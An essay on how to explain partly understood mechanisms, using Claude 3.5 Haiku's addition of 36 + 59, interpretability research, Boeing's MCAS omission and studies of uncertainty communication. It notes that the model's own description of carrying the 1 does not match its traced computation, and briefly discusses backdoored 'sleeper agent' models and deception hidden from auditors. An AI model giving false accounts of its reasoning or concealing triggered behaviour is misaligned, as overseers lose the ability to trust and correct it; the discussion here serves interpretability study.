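Rao's stronger claim about random yes-or-no functions can't be right as stated. The claim is that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But with a million inputs, an explanation could list all but 2,000 of the answers and be wrong on at most 0.2% of inputs. Rao's counting argument does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. In any case, language models are useful because the patterns they learn aren't random.

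According to the paper, however, explanations with a limited scope can be far simpler and still accurate for the inputs they cover. An attribution graph covers only a single prompt, the narrowest possible scope, and can still be too complicated to read. The theorem doesn't explain this difficulty, which comes from the mechanism rather than the relation between inputs and outputs.

### What should researchers aim for?

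Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain networks by their internal mechanisms, disagree about how complete their explanations need to be. Barez and colleagues contrast an "ambitious" approach, aimed at full understanding, with a "pragmatic" one, aimed at finding whatever helps with a particular safety problem.

Critics of the ambitious approach doubt that a large network has a complete description that people could read. Any translation into human concepts loses something, and nobody can say how much without first understanding the original. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adds that the field has no accepted measure of whether an explanation is faithful, and warns of "cherry-picked" achievements. The work is also expensive. *Circuit Tracing* estimates that training 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 3,844 hours on an H100, a powerful AI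 chip, and the leading models are much larger. Some critics would rather spend the money on testing and restricting what models do.

Defenders reply that partial knowledge is already useful. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that understanding mechanisms would help people control models and monitor them in use. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave well until a trigger appears. Ordinary tests can miss the hidden behaviour, but a 2024 study detected it from the models' internal activity. Researchers can also reduce a model's flattery or increase its honesty by adding a suitable pattern to its internal activity, without knowing every step by which the change works.

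A pattern that changes behaviour on one set of examples often works less well on related tasks. Barez and colleagues also report that AI agents investigating other models haven't clearly done better with current interpretability tools than with behavioural tests alone. They still expect looking inside models to remain indispensable in the near term, because it can reveal failures that behavioural tests miss.

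Current tools probably can't explain large models completely, as critics say, but whether this matters depends on what someone needs to know. A partial explanation can be enough to show that a mechanism exists, such as the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Showing that a mechanism *doesn't* exist is much harder. If auditors examine 30% of a model's computation and find nothing deceptive, there could still be deception in the other 70%. They could also miss deception in the part they examined if they studied a replacement model that produces the same outputs in a different way.

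## Why mention a hidden process whose details are unknown?

Researchers often have good evidence that a hidden process affects a system's output long before they can describe the process. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, answers 36 + 59 using at least two parallel paths, but nobody knows exactly how it arrives at an answer when researchers disrupt one of them. Someone explaining the answer to an outsider can mention the part nobody understands or leave it out.

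### What silence implies

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) that listeners assume speakers are trying to cooperate. He thought cooperative speakers follow a maxim of quantity, giving as much information as the conversation requires and no more. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy, and mentions only that the student's English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. Readers assume that the teacher knows more and has a reason for leaving it out, so they conclude that the student is bad at philosophy.

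Something similar happens when a visitor asks a developer how a chatbot got 95, and the developer replies only that it has seen many sums. The reply is true, but the visitor will probably assume it covers everything relevant and conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the model remembered the answer.

The visitor draws this conclusion only because a developer should know whether there is more to say. The same reply from a stranger would suggest only that the stranger knew no more. Silence is therefore most misleading when it comes from someone the audience regards as an expert. The developer can easily correct the false impression, without giving any details, by adding that the model does some calculation that nobody has fully traced.

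The second half of the maxim favours leaving the process out. A user who only wants to know whether 95 is correct doesn't need the extra sentence. Grice's argument supports mentioning a hidden process when the conversation is meant to find out how the answer was produced.

### How well people think they understand

Leaving out a hidden process does more harm because listeners often don't notice the gap themselves. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own understanding of everyday devices. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener, and then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them. Next they tried to answer a question that required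 knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the devices than before.

Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary of the results in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (2011), it was much smaller for facts, such as national capitals, and for the plots of films, and it was absent for procedures, such as cooking pasta. Warning participants about the later test made the drop smaller but didn't remove it, according to a passage from the original paper quoted in Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015). In *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees* (2024), Körner, Schütz and Petersen found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people.

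Later experiments cast some doubt on what the drop measures. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. This shouldn't happen if the drop comes only from discovering gaps in a particular explanation. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, proposes that when people fail to explain something, they notice gaps in their knowledge of it and also feel temporarily less knowledgeable about most other things. In support of this, the drop was related to how badly people had misjudged their understanding, but only for the items they had explained. Some of the measured illusion may therefore be a general loss of confidence, though probably not all of it.

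Rozenblit and Keil also found that the illusion was most robust for devices with visible mechanisms. Someone who can see a bicycle's pedals and chain may mistake seeing the parts for knowing how they work together. Nobody can see the parts that recognise a face or add two numbers, so the illusion could be weaker for those processes. But people who learned to add at school already have an explanation for "95", so they may feel that they understand the model's method.

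Experts can also miss gaps in their own understanding. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes that ordinary people may be able to name only one or two correct parts of a lock or a flush toilet, and that observers in laboratories have found scientists glossing over unknown details in their own theories. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that philosophers should take seriously the possibility that scientists share the illusion. Readers therefore can't always rely on an expert to point out the gaps, because the expert may not have noticed them.

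### Knowing when to ask an expert

According to Keil, science succeeds despite these gaps because scientists rely on each other. Most cognitive scientists who use brain scans have only a modest grasp of how the scanner's signals become a picture, and they defer to colleagues who know more. But nobody can consult an expert about everything, so scientists have to recognise which questions need one. A cell biologist, for example, doesn't ask a specialist whether a cell is moving.

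For this purpose, it may be enough to know that a mechanism is complicated. Jonathan Kominsky, Anna Zamm and Keil tested this idea in three experiments published in 2018 and found that adults and children as young as five broadly agree about which systems are causally complex, and that these judgements are related to when they would seek an expert. Adults expect complex devices to be harder to use than simple ones, and especially harder to repair. As children get older, they base their judgements less on how hard something is to use and more on what is inside it.

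People can therefore know that a phone is complicated and still overestimate how well they understand it. Richardson (2021) points out that both findings hold for the same kinds of object. In five preregistered experiments with 780 adults, Boger and Keil (2024) found that the complexity of an object's hidden mechanism, as opposed to its appearance, influenced visual attention and memory as well as explicit judgements.

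This kind of knowledge can also outlast the details. In *No guts, no glory*, Chuey, McCarthy and colleagues (2021) tested 240 children aged six to nine on their memory for details and their ability to tell who was an expert, either before a video about how combustion engines work, immediately after it, or a week later. They argue that seeing a mechanism leaves children with abstract knowledge that helps them judge expertise, even if they struggle to remember the parts.

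These results only indirectly support mentioning complexity, because the children in the last study saw a real mechanism and the other experiments mostly measured what people already believed. Just telling people that a process is complex might have less effect. The results also suggest that telling them is often unnecessary, since few adults need to hear that a phone is complicated inside. They are more likely to need telling when the output gives no hint of complexity, as with a one-word answer to an easy sum.

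### An automatic function missing from the manual

The pilots' manuals for Boeing's 737 MAX left out an automatic process called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. This software pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing up too steeply and might stall. According to Fortune (2020), Boeing intended MCAS to make the MAX feel exactly like the previous generation of 737s.

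In 2016, Boeing asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it remove references to MCAS from the crew manual, and the FAA agreed, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. AirInsight quotes a congressional finding that the request came hours after Boeing got approval for a redesign of MCAS, which by then also worked at low speeds.

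On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157.

Indonesia's accident investigators found that missing information contributed to the first crash. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports their conclusion that crews could have responded more easily if manuals and training had covered MCAS, or had given more detail about trim, the adjustment MCAS used to move the nose. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the final report's statement that the malfunction led to events the crew "did not understand or know how to resolve".

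The omission was one of many causes. The investigators listed nine contributing factors, and Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes one investigator as saying that the crash would not have happened if any of the nine had been absent. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, also finds several causes: engineers' faulty assumptions, a lack of transparency among Boeing's managers, and poor oversight by the FAA.

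Pilots who don't know a system exists have a different problem from pilots who know about it but not how it behaves. Three flights help show the difference. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same plane with the same fault. By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had sent airlines a message describing MCAS.

| Flight | Had Boeing told airlines about MCAS? | What the crew did | Outcome |
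|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | No | Switched off the trim motor | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | No | Repeatedly trimmed the nose back up | Crashed |
| Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 | Yes, in November 2018 | Switched off the motor, couldn't trim by hand, and apparently switched it back on | Crashed |

Knowing that MCAS existed was neither necessary for surviving a failure nor enough to guarantee survival. The crew of flight 043 dealt with MCAS without knowing about it, because switching off the trim motor works whatever is driving it. The Ethiopian crew flew after Boeing's disclosure and still lost control. Fortune reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot, who presumably knew about MCAS, took more than ten seconds to respond when it activated wrongly, and concluded that the result could be catastrophic. Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that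 pilots would respond within three seconds.

A paragraph about MCAS in the manual could still have helped. Pilots who know that something can push the nose down by itself have a reason to suspect it when the nose drops, and a name for the problem when they report it. The crew of flight 043 did not record in the maintenance log that they had switched off the motor, so the next crew didn't know that this had worked. Nobody can tell whether the paragraph would have changed that.

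Pilots needed to know that MCAS existed, that it relied on one sensor, that it would activate repeatedly, and that they should switch off the motor before the plane was going too fast for them to trim by hand. They didn't need to know how the software calculated its commands. An explanation can leave out most of the mechanism and still be very useful to the person who has to act on it.

MCAS also differs from a language model's arithmetic because Boeing's engineers designed it, so the company mostly had the details it withheld. (The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure did conclude that the project's chief engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it.) The case is good evidence that people should hear about a hidden process and its known effects, but weaker evidence of what they gain from hearing that a process has details nobody knows.

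### A word that feels like an explanation

In "Say Not 'Complexity'", an essay on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, objects to the common habit of saying "complexity" when the mechanism is unknown. He had asked Marcello, a programmer, how an AI might teach itself to solve a Rubik's Cube. When Marcello began to answer that the AI would need complexity to do one thing and complexity to do another, Yudkowsky stopped him and said that the word "doesn't concentrate your probability mass".

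He meant that a useful explanation makes some results more likely, and must therefore make others less likely, because the probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose that researchers are about to disrupt one of the features involved in 36 + 59. The percentages below are invented, but they show the difference between an account of the mechanism and the bare word "complex":

| What changes in the answer | "A separate path supplies the last digit" | "The process is complex" |
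|---|---|---|
| Only the last digit | 85% | 25% |
| Only the tens digit | 5% | 25% |
| Both digits | 5% | 25% |
| Neither digit | 5% | 25% |

In the real experiments, only the last digit changed. That result was 3.4 times as likely under the first account as under the second. If only the tens digit had changed, the result would have been five times as likely under the second account as under the first. The experiments could therefore have counted against the first account, while the word "complex" would have fitted any result equally well.

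Yudkowsky worries more that the word "complexity" stops people thinking. Somebody who doesn't know how a step works puts "complexity" in its place and moves on, believing they have explained it. He suspects that academics are under pressure to do this, because they get more praise for a model that looks complete than for one with a part labelled as unknown.

Experiments suggest something similar happens in readers. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. In one, participants read circular explanations, such as that candy can give off light when crushed because crushing it can produce light. Adding a phrase about colliding "charged leptons" raised satisfaction ratings by about 0.7 points, although it didn't make the explanation easier to understand. The phrase made no clear difference when the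 explanation already covered each step between cause and effect.

Readers seemed to assume that the jargon filled the gap. They noticed gaps in the circular explanations without jargon, but rated the same explanations as less "gappy" with it. Even invented words such as "dryholysis" had this effect, though readers can't have learned anything from a meaningless word.

These results suggest that mentioning a hidden process doesn't always make people more aware of what they don't know. A phrase such as "complex neural computation" could make a bad explanation more satisfying. But Cruz and Lombrozo also found a partial remedy. When people tried to write their own explanations, their satisfaction with the jargon-filled versions fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain versions rose by 0.13.

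### Marking the gap

Yudkowsky thinks people can still talk about what they can't explain. When he and Marcello later worked together and came across something they didn't understand, they would say "magic", as in "X magically does Y". Nobody could mistake this for an explanation, so it reminded them that they still had work to do. He says "complexity" has legitimate uses, and that the mistake is to use it to skip over a mystery.

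The philosopher Carl Craver makes a closely related distinction in his work on explanation in neuroscience. A mechanism sketch, in his terms, describes some parts of a mechanism and leaves others blank. Scientists can mark the blanks with question marks or empty boxes, which show others where to look next, or cover them with what he calls filler terms, such as "process", "encode" or "represent". Filler terms do no harm as long as everyone remembers that they stand for something unknown, but if people forget this, they have only the illusion of an explanation.

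The same words can therefore be a placeholder in one sentence and filler in another. In "The brain recognises a face through complex processing", they are filler, because complexity is given as the answer. "The brain compares the face with stored memories, and nobody knows how it finds the right one so quickly" contains a placeholder, because the reader can see which step is missing. Yudkowsky objects to the first kind of sentence, but his own practice supports using the second.

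"Magic" could still mislead outsiders who don't know the joke. Calling a process unknown can make it seem mysterious, or even impossible to understand. The LessWrong Wiki's *Magic* addresses this by adding that a complicated event always has a physical mechanism, even if the speaker doesn't know what it is. Anyone who says a model's arithmetic is only partly understood should likewise make clear that the part not yet understood is ordinary computation, which researchers may be able to trace.

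### Details that make no difference

Some philosophers argue that a good explanation should leave a great deal out. Michael Strevens defends this view in *Depth* (2008). He starts with a causal account detailed enough to guarantee the event, then removes details or makes them less specific for as long as the account still guarantees it. If a four-kilogram ball breaks a window, and any ball of more than one kilogram thrown at that speed would have broken it, then the exact weight made no difference. Including it makes the explanation worse, because it suggests that the exact weight mattered.

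Robert Batterman and Collin Rice go further in "Minimal Model Explanations" (2014). One of their examples is Ronald Fisher's explanation of why many species produce about equal numbers of males and females. Suppose a generation has 100 males and 50 females, who together have 200 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so males have two offspring each on average and females have four. Parents who produce more daughters will therefore have more grandchildren, and a tendency to have daughters will spread until the numbers even out. The argument works whether chromosomes or temperature determine sex, so describing the chromosomes would not explain why the pattern is so widespread.

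By the same reasoning, an explanation of why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "95" might need to include only that it adds small numbers correctly, because a lookup table, the Clock or a collection of partial rules would all have given the same answer. This objection is much more serious than a complaint about extra words, because it means that mentioning the hidden mechanism could make an explanation worse.

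Strevens's own theory limits how far the argument can go. He doesn't allow an explanation to be so general that it lumps together causes with little in common, and "some mechanism that adds correctly" covers both a stored list and a calculation with waves. Batterman and Rice also require an account of why the omitted details don't matter, like the one Fisher's argument gives for the sex ratio. People who don't know the mechanism often can't give such an account.

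Whether a detail matters also depends on the question and the circumstances. An explanation of a healthy crab's pyloric rhythm can leave out most of the circuit's exact settings, but those settings become important in extreme heat. Similarly, pilots could ignore MCAS on an ordinary flight but not when its sensor failed. In Haiku's case, the hidden mechanism matters little for explaining why the answer was 95, but a great deal for predicting what kind of mistake the model is likely to make and for judging whether its account of carrying the 1 is true.

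A writer can therefore safely leave out a mechanism when there is good reason to think that any plausible alternative would have the same effects in the conditions that matter to the audience. When nobody knows whether that is true, the audience may need to be told so.

### Could anyone refute it?

A claim that unknown complexity lies behind a behaviour can be impossible to refute, because if researchers find none, its defender can say they looked in the wrong place. The claim can also be trivially true. The psychologist Daniel Heck argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (2026) that scientific explanations are always incomplete, because events have many causes and each cause depends on other conditions. If so, saying that one explanation leaves something out doesn't distinguish it from any other.

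Heck recommends that scientists treat all explanations as provisional and test them in ways that could prove them wrong. Formal models help, as does preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions before collecting data. The same standard can apply to a claim about a hidden process, even one with few details. The claim "there is more going on" fails this standard because it rules out nothing, whereas if replacing the Texas features had left the answer unchanged, that would have been evidence against the claim "the model uses an intermediate step about Texas."

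Claims that a hidden process is important are sometimes wrong. Coconut and CODI did about as well on graph puzzles without their hidden reasoning, so it would have been reasonable but wrong to warn that this reasoning was important to their answers. Hidden reasoning was, however, important to Coconut's arithmetic.

A claim about complexity can also be tested, even if it doesn't describe the mechanism. For example, the claim that no short description will predict a model's errors is false if a researcher finds a simple rule that predicts nearly all of the errors on new problems. Because the claim rules out that result, it concentrates some probability, which is what Yudkowsky asked for.

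### When is a mention warranted?

Taken together, these arguments support mentioning a hidden process under four conditions:

1. There is evidence that the process is present in this case and affects the output, and that evidence could have turned out differently.
2. The process matters to the question the audience is asking, in conditions that they are likely to meet.
3. Without the mention, the audience would probably believe something false or fail to seek help when they need it.
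4. The speaker presents the unknown part as a gap and doesn't use it as an explanation.

The first condition excludes a general suspicion that everything is more complicated than it looks. It would also have excluded a claim about Coconut's reasoning on graph puzzles once the experimental results were known. The second excludes the hidden details of Haiku's addition when a user only wants to check a sum. The third excludes a reminder that phones are complicated, since adults already know this. But if a user asks how Haiku got 95 and would otherwise believe that it carried the 1, the first three conditions all hold.

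How much evidence the first condition requires depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An unnecessary sentence in a manual takes a few seconds to read, although hundreds of them will make the important ones hard to find. Leaving out a sentence about software that can push a plane's nose down can do far more harm, so even a modest chance that pilots will need the sentence justifies including it.

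How much a speaker should explain can depend on the audience. Someone who tells a friend "I knew her by her face" has no reason to mention the brain. But a psychologist who explains to a jury how a witness recognised a suspect should mention that recognition involves steps the witness can't observe. Otherwise, jurors may imagine that the witness compared the suspect's face with a mental photograph, and take the witness's confidence as a sign that the two matched.

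## How should an explanation state what it leaves out?

A developer who decides to mention the hidden part of a process still has to find the right words. Here are three answers to someone who asks how Claude 3.5 Haiku got 95 from 36 + 59:

- "It remembers the sum."
- "Complex processes are involved."
- "One part of the network estimates the total while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. Researchers have traced only part of the calculation, and their method doesn't explain how the model brings the right digits together."

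"It remembers the sum" is partly true, because the model has memorised the sums of single digits, as Lindsey and colleagues point out. But there is evidence of a separate path for the last digit, which counts against a single memorised answer. The explanation also doesn't indicate that it leaves anything out.

"Complex processes are involved" is true but useless, because the listener can't tell whether researchers understand most of the calculation or none of it.

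The longest answer is the most informative and the easiest to refute, because it predicts what disrupting each path should do. If researchers learn how the model selects the digits, the answer's second sentence will need updating.

### What to include

A complete explanation has five parts:

1. The behaviour: when someone asks for 36 + 59 in one word, the model answers "95".
2. The known part of the mechanism: one path estimates the sum and another supplies the last digit.
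3. The evidence that there is more: the attribution graph contains error nodes.
4. The size or location of the unknown part: the graph shows which digits attention brought together, but not how the model selected them.
5. The conclusions that depend on the unknown part: nobody can use the graph to predict which other sums the model will get wrong.

No single source recommends all five. The list is a synthesis, and the support for each part comes from a different place.

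Describing the exact behaviour is important because an attribution graph covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs, meaning that each shows a mechanism at work in one context but not how common it is. Their main graph for this sum comes from the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They found the same main features in a second graph, made for the question in ordinary English, so the explanation also applies to what a chatbot user would type.

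Craver's idea of a mechanism sketch supports describing the known steps and marking the missing ones. Lindsey and colleagues similarly include error nodes to give a "more precise sense of how incomplete our explanations are".

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) offers a framework for describing what an explanation leaves out. It separates what people are uncertain about, why they are uncertain, and how uncertain they are. It also distinguishes direct uncertainty, about a claim itself, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the evidence behind it. For example, "The model may use other paths too" expresses direct uncertainty, while "The graph comes from an imperfect copy of the model" expresses indirect uncertainty. An explanation may need to state both.

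Writers should say how large a gap is only if they have a figure for the case at hand. For example, if researchers get satisfying insight into about a quarter of prompts, it doesn't follow that they understand a quarter of the calculation behind "95". Without such a figure, a writer can still say where the gap is.

The 2019 review also describes a much more serious failure, which supports naming the conclusions at risk. The original intelligence assessments of Iraq's weapons had expressed uncertainty, but the dossier the British government published in 2002 removed these warnings or left them unclear. An official inquiry called this a "serious weakness", because readers needed to know the limits of the intelligence behind particular judgements. A general caveat would not have shown them which judgements were weak.

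### Matching the wording to the evidence

Small differences in wording can make very different claims about a mechanism. These four phrases need different evidence:

| Wording | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "must compute something" | The system succeeds at more cases than it could have stored | A model gets most of 1,000 random ten-digit sums right without a calculator |
| "contains information about" | Someone can read the information from the system's internal activity | Some of Haiku's features respond when a sum ends in 5 |
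| "uses" | Changing the information changes the output as predicted, and a suitable control does not | Replacing Haiku's "6 + 9" feature with "9 + 9" changes a predicted year from 1995 to 1998 |
| "works by" | The known steps account for nearly all of the behaviour | In a small network that adds modulo 113, five known waves do as well as the whole network |

A correct answer to 36 + 59 isn't enough to say even that a model "must compute something", because it could have stored the answer. The interventions justify the word "uses" when describing how Haiku handles the last digits. Researchers have traced only part of Haiku's calculation, so "works partly by" is fair, but "works by" would be too strong.

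Writers most often go wrong by saying "uses" when they have only shown "contains information about". Changing the output isn't enough to justify "uses". Eftekharizadeh warns that "perturbable" doesn't mean "causally used". For example, adding random noise to a layer might change "95" to another number, but it wouldn't show that the layer held the last digit.

A successful intervention can be less informative than it looks. In the interventions that Lindsey and colleagues used, the method guarantees that some effects on features in earlier layers will match the graph, so the researchers give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

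Claims that an intervention changed nothing need just as much care. Suppose an intervention reduces the probability of "95" from 90% to 60%. A model that always gives its most likely answer will still reply "95", despite the large effect. Eftekharizadeh therefore measures probabilities as well as text, and doesn't treat identical text as proof that nothing changed. He also rules out increasing the strength of an intervention until the text changes, because that would be searching for a positive result.

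For the same reason, "Haiku doesn't carry the 1" is slightly too strong. "Researchers found no carrying step in the part they traced" is accurate and still warns readers that the model's own account is unreliable.

### One explanation at three lengths

A general reader needs the main idea and a clear statement that it is incomplete:

> When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one part of it estimates the total while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. It doesn't seem to add the way people learn to at school. Researchers have traced only part of the calculation.

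Anthropic's account for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes the two paths in much the same way. It also states that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. But this caveat appears in the introduction, well before the section on arithmetic. It belongs next to the claim it affects, because someone who reads only the arithmetic section won't see it.

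A user who relies on the answer cares more about whether it is right:

> 95 is correct, and you can check it by adding the numbers yourself and carrying the 1. The model describes the same method if you ask how it got 95, but that doesn't match what researchers found inside it. They haven't traced enough of the calculation to say which other sums the model will get wrong, so a calculator is safer if a mistake would matter.

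This version leaves out the two paths because knowing about them wouldn't change what the user should do. It includes the fact that the model's account is false because the user might otherwise take that account as evidence that the model adds reliably.

A researcher needs to know what the evidence is and where it stops:

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", an attribution graph built from a replacement model with 30 million features shows a low-precision path leading to "the sum is near 92" and another path leading from the last digits, 6 and 9, to "the sum ends in 5". Reversing the "ends in 6" or "ends in 9" features in the original model changed only the last digit of the answer, which supports the view that the paths are separate. In a journal citation, replacing the "6 + 9" feature with "9 + 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The graph copies the original model's attention patterns,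 so it doesn't explain how the model selects the digits, and its error nodes have no interpretation. The experiments don't show how the model reaches an answer after one path is disrupted, or whether it adds longer numbers the same way.

Few of a model's answers will ever be traced in detail. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, people need a few hours to understand the traced circuits, even for a prompt of tens of words. If a user asks how the model added 47 and 28 and nobody has examined that sum, the honest reply is that researchers have partly traced a similar one.

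### How people respond to uncertain numbers

Writers may worry that admitting a gap will make readers trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known evidence on this, from five experiments with 5,780 people in total.

In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The text on unemployment gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work in the UK. Some participants saw only the estimate. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust from 1 to 7. These are the averages across all three topics:

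| Message | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The verbal statement clearly reduced trust in both the number and the writers, while the range had no statistically significant effect on either. Across the four online experiments combined, the verbal statement reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, and the range reduced it by 0.15. The verbal statement also slightly reduced trust in the source, but the range did not.

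Changing "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. In an experiment with 1,200 people, adding only the word "estimated" didn't make the number seem more uncertain. If readers treat "partly" in the same way, "works partly by" may not be enough to alert them to a gap, and the writer should state the gap in a separate sentence.

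The last experiment ran on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article answered questions about the unemployment rate. Readers who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the figure of 3.9% thought the figure slightly more uncertain than readers who saw no range, but they trusted it just as much. These readers chose to take part, and all five studies took place in the UK.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in 12 countries. On the same seven-point scale, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and a verbal statement of uncertainty by 0.26. Only the verbal statement reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, the verbal statement again reduced trust in the number, but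 neither format affected trust in the source. Kerr and colleagues advise communicators who have a range not to replace it with a general statement that there is some uncertainty.

Reviews mostly agree that communicating uncertainty has small effects. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies individually found no effect. Only seven were free of major methodological problems, and most used fictitious communicators, whom participants had no existing reason to trust or distrust.

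The audience's beliefs may also matter. In the 2020 experiments, people's attitudes to immigration didn't change how they responded to uncertainty about migration figures. But Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) argue in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that prior beliefs can explain some of the differences in how people respond. They predicted that mentioning uncertainty would reduce trust more when the evidence supports what someone already believes.

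A loss of trust isn't always bad. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people who had never considered that a figure might be uncertain have good reason to trust it less once they learn that it is. Claiming too much certainty can also reduce trust later. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of announcements about COVID-19 vaccines. When a vaccine turned out to be less effective than the announcement had suggested, trust in the government representative fell less among people whose announcement had included uncertainty. A developer who presents today's account of 36 + 59 as complete risks a similar loss of trust if it turns out not to be.

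### How admitted limits affect reliance on AI

People who use an AI system need to trust it when it is likely to be right and doubt it when it isn't. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about a system's limits affects how well people do this. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. Each assessment came with a score for the likelihood of cancer, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that most influenced the result.

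Before rating the cases, participants received one of five introductions. One showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the system's assessment of the same lesion. Only this introduction reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the system's real performance. But the set of cases people saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. Participants also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

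Explaining why a system makes mistakes can lead people to rely on it more. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) summarises an experiment in which this happened with a simulated decision aid. The extra reliance is useful if the explanation helps people recognise when a mistake is likely, but if it only makes the mistakes seem excusable, they may rely on the aid too much.

More detail can cause similar problems. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research which found that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. An ordinary user might therefore be reassured by the researcher's version of the 36 + 59 explanation because it sounds plausible, not because they have checked it. Users also can't assume that a model's answer will include its limits. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models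 systematically failed to express their uncertainty, which could lead people to rely on wrong answers.

### Not knowing a mechanism

Most of these experiments concern uncertainty about a number or a prediction, which is different from not knowing how something works. The 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues illustrates the difference with a coin that someone has flipped and covered. The chance of heads is one half, and a possible imbalance in the coin makes that number only slightly uncertain. But if the coin came from a trickster, it might have two heads. How much to worry about that depends on what else people know and is hard to express as a number.

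An unknown mechanism is harder still, because nobody can list all the possibilities. The review gives "a scientific mechanism that has not yet been formulated" as an example of a "none of the above" option, and notes how difficult it is to assign such an option a probability. The advice to give a range is of limited use here, because the possible mechanisms for adding 36 and 59 can't be ordered from lowest to highest.

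Research on admitting gaps in knowledge is more relevant here, but its results are mixed. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describe a study in which students read news articles about cancer research and found the scientists more trustworthy when they acknowledged the limitations of their work. When researchers repeated the study in shopping malls, the admissions improved only the journalists' credibility. In another study, people trusted a scientist less for calling an estimate of how common long COVID is "of limited significance", although such a strong statement may have cast doubt on the whole finding.

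The type of uncertainty also seems to matter. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed 48 experiments in *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* and found that disagreement among scientists never had positive effects. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* and found that admitting epistemic uncertainty, which they distinguish from disagreement and technical uncertainty, increased credibility very slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations.

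A vague label for what is unknown can mislead people. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making in a public health context* (2022) reports that people treated evidence of "uncertain" quality much like evidence of low quality, and that giving a reason for the label didn't help. Someone who hears only that a model's arithmetic is "not fully understood" might likewise conclude that it is unreliable. That doesn't follow, because researchers can measure how often a model adds correctly without knowing how it does so.

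Strydhorst and Landrum (2026), in *Too sure or not sure enough?*, studied something closer to an unknown mechanism. They gave Americans extracts from journalism that presented brain imaging as either full of uncertainty or fairly certain. They suggest that trust may depend on whether the scientists' uncertainty matches the amount that knowledgeable readers will tolerate. But uncertainty about a whole field still differs from one missing step in an explanation.

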